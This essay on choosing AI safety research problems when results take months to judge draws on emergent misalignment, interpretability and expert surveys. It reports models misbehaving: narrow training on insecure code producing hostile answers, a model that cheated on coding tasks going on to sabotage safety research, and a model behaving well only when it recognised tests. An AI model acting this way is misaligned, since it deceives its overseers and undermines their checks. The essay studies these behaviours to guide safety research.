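# Choosing research problems in AI safety when results take months to judge

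## What researchers choose, and how long they wait to learn whether it was right

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing severe harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their developers never intended. Much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and are then trained further to be helpful. One open problem is to work out when narrow training will make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Another is to detect backdoors, hidden triggers such as a string of characters that switch a model from helpful to malicious behaviour. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit Truthful AI, discusses both in a 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.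 Other researchers work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, simple tools that read a model's internal activity for signs of some property, such as deception.

A researcher can work on very few of these questions at once. Problem selection means deciding which one to spend the next months or years on, as opposed to how to carry out the work. It is hard to do well, and harder to learn, because the feedback loop is long, meaning that evidence about whether a decision was good arrives long after the decision.

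### One project, from idea to paper

Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a project into four stages: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. He says this scheme has worked for him across more than twenty papers he has supervised. It fits one well-documented project closely enough to show how the months were spent.

Ideation, the choice of a problem or domain, can take a long search, or a mentor can simply hand a problem over. Jan Betley recounts in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that in October 2024 he and his colleagues had just submitted a paper on whether language models can describe their own behaviour. They could have released it soon afterwards, but they decided to strengthen it with more experiments, and they had a backlog of failed ones to draw on. One of these tested whether a model that had learned to write code with security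 holes could report that it was doing so. Betley gave it low priority and spent the first month on other things.

Researchers explore to gain information, often before they have a hypothesis. Nanda says they might start with a question as loose as what changes in a model when it learns to chat. He thinks junior researchers get stuck at this stage because they believe they should already have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step. Betley had neither when he was playing with the insecure-code model and asked it how aligned it was with human values. Its ratings were much lower than the original model's. A colleague, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and eventually got a plainly hostile answer.

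Understanding begins once researchers have a specific claim to test, and the aim is to convince themselves that it is true or false. Here the claim was that training on insecure code alone had made the model behave badly in general, an effect the team named emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, against 0% for the original. They then varied the training data to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The effect also largely vanished when the insecure code stayed the same but the user had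 asked for it, for instance for teaching, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. To check that the result was not a fluke of one training run, Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the insecure-code training ten times and each of the control conditions six times.

Distillation means reducing the findings to a few claims and gathering evidence that would persuade a sceptical outsider, which is harder than persuading yourself. Nanda warns against leaving it to the last minute, because people often find the flaws in a project only when they write it up.

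In October, Betley's team set out to study self-knowledge, but they ended up with a finding about generalisation. A good part of their choice of problem came midway through the project, when someone decided that an odd answer was worth another afternoon's work.

### Three delays

The wait for a result was fairly short. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk from April of that year, dates the first paper to February, less than five months after the October deadline. That is not unusual. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) reports that people new to the field can often publish a top conference paper within a few months in a mentoring programme. He also found his students markedly more productive from one half-year to the next, and credits much of the gain to better AI coding tools, so this wait is probably shrinking. (Peer review is slower: the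 journal *Nature* received the later version of the emergent misalignment paper in April 2025 and published it in January 2026.)

Researchers then have to wait for others to use the result, which also happened with emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers reproduced it in models that write out their reasoning. A team at Anthropic rebuilt the experiment in a setup close to the company's real training process, and found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to try to sabotage safety research. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, used the effect as a case study in why models generalise as they do.

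But follow-up papers are only one kind of use, and the easiest to see. Evans also worked with Anthropic on persona vectors, a method for finding and adjusting the internal activity that corresponds to traits such as malice or flattery. About a year later, in 2026, 80,000 Hours asked him whether AI companies were applying it. He said that Anthropic's public reports showed it was tracking similar internal states, but that he did not know whether it used the exact technique. An outside researcher with no collaborator at the company would presumably know less than Evans, who had co-authored the work.

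The last delay, until the work changes the level of risk, has no fixed end. Suppose a company reads a paper, changes how it trains its models, and so never builds one that would have done serious damage. The outcome looks the same as if the danger had been imaginary, and to tell the two cases apart someone would have to know what would have happened without the paper. Evans gives an example of this uncertainty. Anthropic had built models for internal use that would answer any request, including harmful ones, in order to measure dangerous capabilities, and these models turned out to have picked up some malicious tendencies the company never intended. Researchers caught this, but no one knows how much harm would have followed if they had missed it, or how valuable the research was that led people to look for such tendencies.

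### How much a researcher can learn from experience

Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly feedback arrives. Writing, running and debugging an experiment, or reading a single result, gives feedback in minutes to hours. Feedback takes days for understanding the field's concepts and writing up results. It takes weeks for prioritising, which includes choosing the next experiment, deciding when to abandon a direction, and spotting a bad idea without first spending a project on it. It takes months for coming up with good research ideas, which he treats as the core of research taste, the judgement that guides open-ended decisions. Some skills fit more than one category. For example, anyone can read a plot in a minute, but learning to notice when it doesn't support the claim takes far longer. He says his own field, interpretability, has unusually short feedback loops, so feedback in other research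 directions may be slower than these estimates suggest.

A researcher who runs five experiments a day sees over a thousand results in a working year, but if projects last four months, they find out only three times in that year whether they chose the right project.

How long would it take to find out from such verdicts whether someone chooses well? Say that 30% of projects in a field succeed, and that a particular researcher's true rate is 50%, which would make them very good. The standard formula for comparing one observed proportion with a known baseline, as the *One-Sample Proportion Calculator* gives it, is

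$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the baseline rate (0.3) and $p_1$ the researcher's rate (0.5). The two $z$ values set how often the test may err. With $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, it wrongly flags a researcher who is merely at the baseline 5% of the time; with $z_{\beta} = 0.84$, it detects the good one 80% of the time. The top line comes to 0.898 + 0.421 = 1.319. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives 43.5, so 44 projects, or between 14 and 15 years at three a year.

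The formula relies on a normal approximation, and JMP (2026), the documentation of a statistics package, advises checking such figures against an exact calculation. An exact calculation would change the answer by a few projects, but the size of the gap in success rates matters much more. A researcher who succeeds 70% of the time would stand out after 11 projects, or nearly four years, while one who succeeds 40% of the time would need 172 projects, or 57 years.

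The 14-year figure is also optimistic. It assumes that success is a yes or no, that a researcher's judgement stays the same throughout, and that the outcome of each project is known when it ends. The last assumption holds only if "success" means producing a result. If it means that others used the result, the outcome is known later, and if it means that risk fell, the outcome may never be known. Nanda's advice to work in sprints of one to two weeks, and to decide after each whether to continue, does give faster feedback, since 44 two-week sprints fit into less than two years. But sprints measure whether a line of work is going somewhere, which is useful to know but different from whether it was worth starting.

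### Good decisions and good outcomes

With so few results, luck can easily outweigh judgement. If the researcher with a 50% success rate and one at the 30% baseline each complete three projects in a year, the better chooser has a one in eight chance of failing at all three and about a 46% chance of having no more successes than the other.

A decision therefore needs to be judged separately from its outcome. A decision is good if it was the best bet given what the researcher knew at the time. A researcher might have to choose between an ambitious project with a 30% chance of a result worth 10 units and a safe one with a 90% chance of a result worth 2. The ambitious project is the better bet because its expected value is 3, compared with 1.8 for the safe one, but it fails 70% of the time. If two colleagues take one project each, there is a 63% chance that they will see the better decision fail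 and the worse one succeed.

Betley acknowledges that the emergent misalignment result owed a lot to chance. The team could have published the earlier paper without further experiments. The effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so the team would probably have missed it with a smaller dataset. Betley cannot say why he asked the model about its alignment, which was not the point of the experiment. Even the final wording of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. He does not remember the early wording, but at that rate ten tries would have had only a 40% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer.

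Giving the experiment low priority was probably not a mistake. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict the result, and Evans knows of no theory that had predicted it. Given what anyone knew in October 2024, the insecure-code experiment was a leftover idea with modest prospects. Smaller decisions deserve the credit, such as returning to the backlog and following up an answer that made no sense. Nanda also attributes his rapid success mostly to luck. He told 80,000 Hours that he had entered a tiny field just as it began to grow, though he added that he was good at taking opportunities. Both men's results reflect luck as well as judgement, so the results alone are not a good reason to copy their choices.

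### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

If outcomes say so little, a researcher needs some way of assessing a choice before making it. The most common starting point comes from charity evaluation. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject. It has three ratios:

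$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}$$

$$\text{tractability} = \frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}$$

$$\text{neglectedness} = \frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra unit of resources}}$$

Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per extra unit of resources. For AI safety, "good done" means severe harm averted, and the unit can be a dollar or, as here, a year of one researcher's time. The figures below are invented.

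| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers already at work | 10 | 200 |
| Harm averted by a full solution | 1,000 units | 5,000 units |
| Importance (units per 1% solved) | 10 | 50 |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more resources) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness (% increase from one more researcher) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Harm averted by one more researcher-year | 10 units | 2.5 units |

Problem B matters five times as much as problem A, but one more researcher would increase the effort on A by 10% and the effort on B by only 0.5%. If the problems are equally tractable, that researcher would do four times as much good on A. B would have to be four times as tractable as A for the researcher to do equal good on either.

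The headcount is the only input here that a researcher can look up. Researchers must wait longest to learn how much harm a solution would avert, and they can learn what share of a problem extra work will solve, at best, only after the work is done. They may therefore rely too much on neglectedness because it is the easiest factor to measure. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and uses this framework, gives the factor too much weight. In the table, A ranks higher only on the assumption that a 1% increase in effort produces the same progress in a field of ten people as in a field of two hundred. This assumption holds if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* names a strong departure from such returns as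 one reason that tractability might differ greatly between problems.

*ITN 201* also notes that doubling the investment in some vast problems might not solve any meaningful share of them, because people can work on only a small part of them today. It suggests redefining the problem as that part and lowering the importance score to match. For someone planning a four-month project, that part may be a single question about one kind of training data.

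## Importance: reasoning back from the risk to the project

A problem's importance is the severe harm that a solution would prevent, so it depends on others using the solution. For example, a method for catching deceptive models prevents no harm if no company uses it.

Importance differs from scientific significance, which is how much an answer would change what researchers understand, and from publishability, which is whether reviewers would accept the paper. *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, gives examples. Critch rates research areas by how much they help existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. Research on keeping systems reliable when their surroundings change is well established, but he rates its helpfulness 1 out of 10, partly because companies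 need such reliability to sell products. The work he praises in that area, on the structure of robust human institutions, had eight citations when he wrote. He rates agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, 3 for helpfulness but 8 for educational value, meaning what a person learns from it about the risk.

Feedback from reviewers and readers arrives before the research's effects on the world do, so a researcher who ignores this delay will probably come to favour the two qualities that reviewers and readers respond to.

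### From a harm to a project

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which researchers expect a result to lower risk. A researcher can build one backwards by starting at the harm, asking what would have to happen just beforehand to prevent it, and repeating the question for each answer until they reach something a few people could do in a few months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends a version of this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team picks a stepping-stone goal that a plausible theory of change depends on, then turns it into a task researchers can attempt on today's models.

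One of the team's main examples comes from the alignment tests Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. A theory of change for this kind of project, working back from the risk, might run as follows.

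| What has to happen | How the link could fail |
|---|---|
| No company releases a model that would cause severe harm of its own accord | The harm comes from elsewhere, for instance from people misusing an obedient model |
| Managers hold back a model when tests show it is misaligned | Competitors are close behind, or the evidence is too weak to persuade anyone |
| Tests show how the model behaves when nobody is testing it | The test scenarios are so contrived that the results don't carry over to real use |
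| Researchers can stop the model from recognising tests | The method creates bad behaviour instead of uncovering it |
| The method still works on later, more dangerous models | Later models work so differently that the method no longer applies |
| The project: suppress test awareness in a current model | No method works, or the model was only noticing that the scenario was fictional |

Lindsey's team might have created the bad behaviour themselves if the direction they subtracted also carried concepts related to misalignment. The 8% would then be weak evidence of what the model would have done by itself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* considers this unlikely for Sonnet but lists it as something to check.

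Suppose each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones below it hold. The whole chain has a 26% chance of holding, and if one link's chance is 20% instead, that falls below 7%. These estimates can be too low, because a result can often become useful in several ways. For example, outside auditors might use the same method even if the company's managers ignore it. The exercise is still worth an afternoon, mainly because it shows which link is weakest. Someone who concludes that managers would release the model anyway has a reason to work on release rules instead of test awareness.

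Researchers can also write a theory of change forwards, starting from a tool. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) summarises pragmatic interpretability as applying interpretability skills to concrete problems, quickly developing tools for monitoring and control, and so having a measurable effect on issues such as detecting hidden goals. Each step is plausible, but the chain stops at detection and leaves open who would act on it. A researcher who is free to choose where the chain ends can connect almost any skill to some safety problem, so a forward chain is weaker evidence of importance than a backward one.

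### Two early scorecards

Critch's essay scores ten existing research areas, using numbers he calls entirely subjective. He rates each area's helpfulness and educational value, and estimates how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. Six of the ten areas are enough to show the spread of scores, which are all out of 10.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
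|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Robustness to changing conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

These scores depend on Critch's account of the risk and how research can reduce it, so a reader who rejects that account has little reason to keep them. Critch thinks technical research helps mainly by preparing for demands that governments and the public will make of AI companies over the following 10 to 30 years. If a technique for meeting a demand already exists, a company will find it harder to claim that the demand is impossible, and regulators can reasonably insist on it. He also believes that aligning one system with one person is not enough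 to keep a society full of such systems safe. He therefore ranks accountability high and preference learning, which many people would consider central to alignment, near the bottom.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside use different criteria in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), part of their Pragmatic AI Safety series. They give each research area one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They also ask how much general progress in AI would help with the problem, and how much progress on the problem would make AI more capable. Research on honest AI, which tries to make models assert only what they hold to be true, gets three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes, gets the same scores except for neglectedness, where it gets one dot.

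Of the first nine areas they discuss, eight receive the full three dots for importance. With so coarse a scale, importance hardly affects the ranking, and the other two factors settle it. Critch's helpfulness scores run from 1 to 8, so they do separate the areas, though one person's sense of the difference between a 6 and a 7 may not mean much. (A later expert survey covers 105 areas.)

Critch ranks interpretability joint first for helpfulness and considers it fairly neglected. Hendrycks and Woodside, who call the area transparency, agree that it is important but give it a single dot for both neglectedness and tractability, the only one of their nine areas to score that low on both. They point out that it already had a large community and plenty of funding, including tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the American defence research agency. They also say it had failed to meet its own goals,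 such as finding a function that another person had deliberately hidden in a model.

Researchers have since met a version of that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other groups tried to find it. Interpretability tools can help with this, although some solutions amounted to an elaborate search through the training documents. The low score for tractability seems more accurate if it refers to complete understanding. The DeepMind team says that reverse-engineering a network almost completely still feels far out of reach, and it has stopped making that its main aim. Hendrycks commented under the post that this outcome was entirely foreseeable. So by 2025 there was evidence for both scores, depending on how much understanding a theory of change requires.

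### Bottlenecks and partial measures

The question of how much understanding is enough is part of a wider disagreement about what makes research important. One view is that important work removes a bottleneck, an obstacle that keeps today's methods from aligning systems far more capable than people. The other is that work is important if it lowers the risk by a worthwhile amount, even if it solves nothing completely. Neel Nanda takes the second view of interpretability. According to the summary of his July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided other techniques fill the gaps.

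Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, attacked this attitude in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He wrote that a generation of safety researchers had acquired a "marginalist" mindset. His examples included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, forecasting, alarming demonstrations and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). He also quoted Buck Shlegeris as writing that he spends most of his time on relatively cheap measures that AI companies could adopt on a low safety budget. Ngo said that everyone seemed to have given up. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, similarly argues that the field works on what is easy.

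Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that some people do believe such measures can reduce risk substantially. He argued that most progress comes from partial measures, so anyone who thinks they could succeed should generally favour them. He named several that he thought could prevent a catastrophe, including AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, and reading a model's written reasoning for warning signs.

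Ngo then said that "marginalist" had been a poor choice of word because it combined two complaints. The first was that some researchers no longer try to make models more aligned and instead produce work whose main use is political, such as evidence to persuade lawmakers. The second was that others do try, but work like engineers. He wanted more people to work like scientists, and he recognised such work by two signs: it might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it worked, people would know in advance that it had. Shah accepted the distinction but pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes a great deal of what most people call science. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenarios of AI development were on Ngo's list, objected that his own work hardly counted as marginal, since he was making forecasts and proposing plans meant to solve nearly all the problems.

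Ngo placed pragmatic interpretability somewhere between these kinds of work. He wrote that stopping models from behaving differently under test could be one step in an engineering process that fixes misalignment, but that it could also drift towards producing evidence for politicians and company leaders. Producing evidence depends on the link in the table above where managers have to act on what the tests show. Ngo counts this dependence on persuasion as a weakness, but someone who expects managers or lawmakers to respond to evidence could see it as the theory of change working as planned.

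Much of the dispute depends on the current chance of avoiding catastrophe. Shah argued that success in a complex situation usually follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, so many things should be able to improve the odds if the outcome is in real doubt. He therefore found it odd that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50% and still expected so little from engineering. Suppose a set of partial measures multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 1.5. If the chance of avoiding it is 70%, the measures raise the odds from 7:3 to 10.5:3, which is a 78% chance and a gain of almost eight percentage points. If the chance is only 5%, the same measures add about two points.

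Shah also described a case in which his argument would fail. Suppose there is a 70% chance that we live in a world where success is 99% likely, and a 30% chance that we live in one where it is 1% likely. The overall chance of success is still about 70%. But multiplying the odds by 1.5 in each world now adds only 0.4 points on average, because the same change in odds moves a probability much less when it is already close to 0% or 100%. Two researchers can thus agree on the overall risk and differ by a factor of twenty on what partial measures are worth. Shah thought few people held this two-world view, and Ngo did not say that he did.

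The number of chances for failure also matters. Critch imagines a million uses of some operation, any one of which could cause a catastrophe. People would need to be about 99.99994% sure that each use is safe to be even 55% sure that all of them are. A safeguard that works 90% of the time is almost useless against a danger of that kind, but it helps a lot when people can recover from failures, because it leaves only a tenth as many. The importance of a project on partial safeguards therefore depends on whether its theory of change concerns failures people can recover from, and a researcher can usually settle that before starting.

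Interpretability researchers have a version of this argument. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to both the pragmatic position and an ambitious one that seeks a full, bottom-up account of networks, and argues that each gets something important right and misses something. One commenter under the DeepMind post thought that looking for principled approaches often produces more ideas than looking for the easiest fix, even if no single discovery solves alignment. On that view, aiming at the bottleneck is useful even if nobody removes it.

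### Work that makes things worse

Importance can be negative, but the numbers so far cover only problems whose solution helps at least a little. Safety research can do harm by speeding up the development of more capable AI, or by giving people unwarranted confidence in a system.

Hendrycks and Woodside check for the first danger in every area, and the check changes how they define some of the problems. For example, they prefer research on honesty to research on truthfulness. An honest model only has to report what it believes, but a truthful model has to be right about the world, and making models right more often makes them more capable. They recommend similar care in choosing a measure. The Brier score, a common way of grading probability estimates, rewards accuracy as well as well-judged confidence, so a researcher who tries to improve it may end up improving general ability. This kind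 of check takes very little effort, and a researcher can do it on the first day.

An assessment of a research area's effect on capabilities is less reliable as a forecast. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that transparency research had not affected capabilities, since its insights had not helped anyone improve a model. But that is also part of the evidence that the research wasn't working. If researchers came to understand models well, they might also learn how to improve them, and the area would need a new assessment just as it became useful.

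In other cases the safety goal and the dangerous capability are very similar. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo worries that Resolution, an organisation that plans to automate alignment research, may produce a lot of progress on capabilities, because he thinks a system that can do alignment research is so similar to one that can make AI more capable. The same argument would apply to any organisation doing this work. Ngo published it after Resolution had withdrawn a job offer to him, though he says he had shared the concern in writing during the interviews.

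False assurance is harder to check for because at first it looks like success. In Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. If nobody had asked why, the company would have had a better safety result than before and less reason to believe it. Better tests can make this problem worse if managers trust them too much. A theory of change should therefore include what people will do if the result is wrong, as well as if it is right.

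Ngo and Shah draw different conclusions from these risks. Ngo regards agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as roughly the only parts of AI safety that are robustly good. He is unsure whether evaluations, most governance work or training models on human feedback do good or harm on average. Shah grants that any reasonable part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he says the same of nearly any action, including donating to a malaria charity, and he expects the field as a whole to reduce risk substantially. A project with a 90% chance of lowering the risk by one unit and a 10% chance of raising it by one lowers it by 0.8 units on average. The harm would have to be nine times as large as the benefit for the project's expected value to be zero. A reason to expect harm that large would be a good argument against a project, but the mere possibility of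 harm is a weak one because it applies to almost any action.

### Deadlines

A result also has to arrive in time. Suppose it becomes useless on some future date, perhaps because a system too powerful to correct has already been released, and suppose the chance of reaching that date is the same every year. If the median date is $m$ years away, the chance that a result finished after $t$ years still comes in time is

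$$V(t) = 2^{-t/m}$$

because each period of $m$ years halves the chance that the date is still to come. Current forecasts give very different values for $m$. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", about two years from now, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", about six years away. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), reported a median of 2050 among its experts, 24 years away, and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records.

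| Time to finish | Median 2 years away | Median 6 years away | Median 24 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| 1 year | 71% | 89% | 97% |
| 3 years | 35% | 71% | 92% |
| 10 years | 3% | 31% | 75% |

The forecasts disagree partly because they predict different milestones. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much higher bar than "weakly general". Its medians also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance, so a three-year project would keep slightly more of its value than the last column suggests. The project on test awareness needs to be finished before a company relies on tests to release a seriously dangerous model, and that could happen before or after any of these milestones. Some results might also remain useful long after general AI arrives.

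These percentages matter most when long projects compete with short ones. In three years a researcher could complete nine four-month projects or a single long one. If time were unlimited, the long project would have to be worth more than nine short ones to be the better choice. With a median of 24 years, the threshold is 9.4, because some of the short results arrive much earlier. With a median of two years, it rises to about 15. Short timelines are a reason to demand more of an ambitious project, but someone who thinks it would remove a real bottleneck might well value it at more than 15 small improvements.

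The table's figures also depend on the assumption of a constant yearly chance. If a researcher knew that the deadline was exactly two years away, a three-year project would be worthless and a one-year project would lose nothing. The table also leaves out the time others need to adopt a result. If adoption takes two years, a three-year project has to finish two years before the deadline. With a two-year median, this lowers its chance of being useful in time from 35% to 18%.

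Few researchers can be sure which forecast to believe. A researcher who gives equal weight to forecasts with medians of two and 24 years should expect a three-year project to keep about 64% of its value, and should want it to be worth about 11 short projects.

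## Tractability: estimating progress before starting

A three-year project that would be worth 11 short ones is still a poor choice if it would make no progress. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra work or money produces on a problem. Researchers have to estimate it before they start, and they may be tempted to judge it by what they can already see, such as how easily a first result comes or how quickly experiments give feedback.

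A few years ago, interpretability research was easy to begin and gave fast feedback. According to *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a forum post about automating alignment research, people could get interesting-looking results by explaining perhaps 40–60% of what lay behind some behaviour of a model, but what they cared about plausibly required explaining 99% or more. If that is right, an extra month of work produced little progress on the problem that mattered.

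Protecting AI models from theft by powerful states is the opposite kind of problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for purpose-built facilities with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. Building one would presumably be slow and expensive, and the owners might not learn for years whether it had kept a determined attacker out. But RAND says the technologies are already proven, so funding should produce fairly predictable progress.

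Tractability is also separate from personal fit, which is how much faster one person would progress than a typical researcher. Someone with ten years in hardware security would get much further on that data centre than an interpretability researcher. That is a good reason for the two to choose different problems, but a funder deciding where an extra million dollars would produce the most progress needs an estimate for the whole field.

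### What 53 experts thought $10 million would buy

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to collect such estimates for all of technical safety and security research. They started with a published overview of safety problems in language models and, with help from about 15 experts, revised it into a list of 105 research areas in 20 categories. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate the areas, and 53 did. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated about ten areas each.

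For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings. The ten areas with the highest scores follow.

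| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
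| Testing for hacking capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Metrics and tests for groups of interacting agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of groups of interacting agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
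| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Practical testing and monitoring ranked well, and traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom. According to the summary, respondents considered eight areas highly important but did not think $10 million would achieve much in them.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
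| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Security of model weights and their keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing (processing data in protected hardware) | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
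| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The full results add a ninth area with a smaller gap, iterated distillation and amplification, in which people use weaker AIs to help train stronger ones. "Not tractable" is a strong description of these scores, because a 3 means neutral and only two of the eight areas averaged less than that. The study of models' reasoning even appears in the survey's list of the 15 most promising areas, although O'Brien and colleagues say they required an average tractability score of at least 4.

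The order at the top depends on very few answers. Only three people rated the importance of the first area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its promise would have dropped to 18.4 and the area would have fallen to sixth place. Four of the top five areas had only three or four raters, while the average area had about five. Luck may have helped those four reach the top, since small groups produce extreme averages more often than large ones. The scores for monitoring agents, with nine raters, and for detecting hidden capabilities, with 16, are more reliable.

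The raters also had a stake in the results. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written the papers used as examples of each area, and asked them to rate the areas they knew best. These people know more than anyone about what the next $10 million could do, but they have also built their careers on these areas. Because responses were anonymous, nobody could check whether people favoured their own areas. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a sign of broad optimism, but the result would probably be much the same if every respondent simply believed in their own work. Different people also rated different areas, so a gap of 0.1 between two averages may only mean that one group was more generous.

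The two-year window disadvantages slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, and the requirement that progress be "measurable" probably does too. Someone who builds a test for hacking skills has a product to show within months, whereas a theorist might make two years of real progress that an outsider could barely measure. RAND's claim about secure data centres suggests that an area can also score low because $10 million is too little, even if engineers already know what to do.

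A fixed sum also tends to have more effect in a smaller field, so these tractability scores already include some neglectedness. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 20 people for two years, which is 120 times the work in one person's four-month project. An individual can use the survey to see where a large group might make progress, but every area on the list will have good and bad four-month projects.

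The security company Irregular and RAND found a similar split between importance and ease in their 2026 agenda for AI security, which drew on more than 20 experts. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* says that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. They tend to need governments, partnerships between companies, or deep technical work such as making confidential computing widely usable. The most cost-effective priorities were more modest: shared resources, protocols for assessing systems, and ways of responding to incidents. Both studies relied on expert opinion, so their agreement doesn't prove much, but it makes it less likely that the pattern in the survey came from a handful of unusual raters.

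### First steps, pilots and baselines

A researcher can learn more about a project by starting a small version of it. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* says that breaking down the important problems it lists and researching what is feasible is very high leverage. This work is often a project in itself that one person can finish.

The easiest way to check tractability is to name the first concrete step. "Eliciting latent knowledge" is too broad to start on directly, but a researcher could start by training a small model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer, then testing whether a probe of its internal activity recovers the right ones. If a researcher can't find a step like that after a few days of trying, any estimate of the project's tractability is a guess about the topic as a whole.

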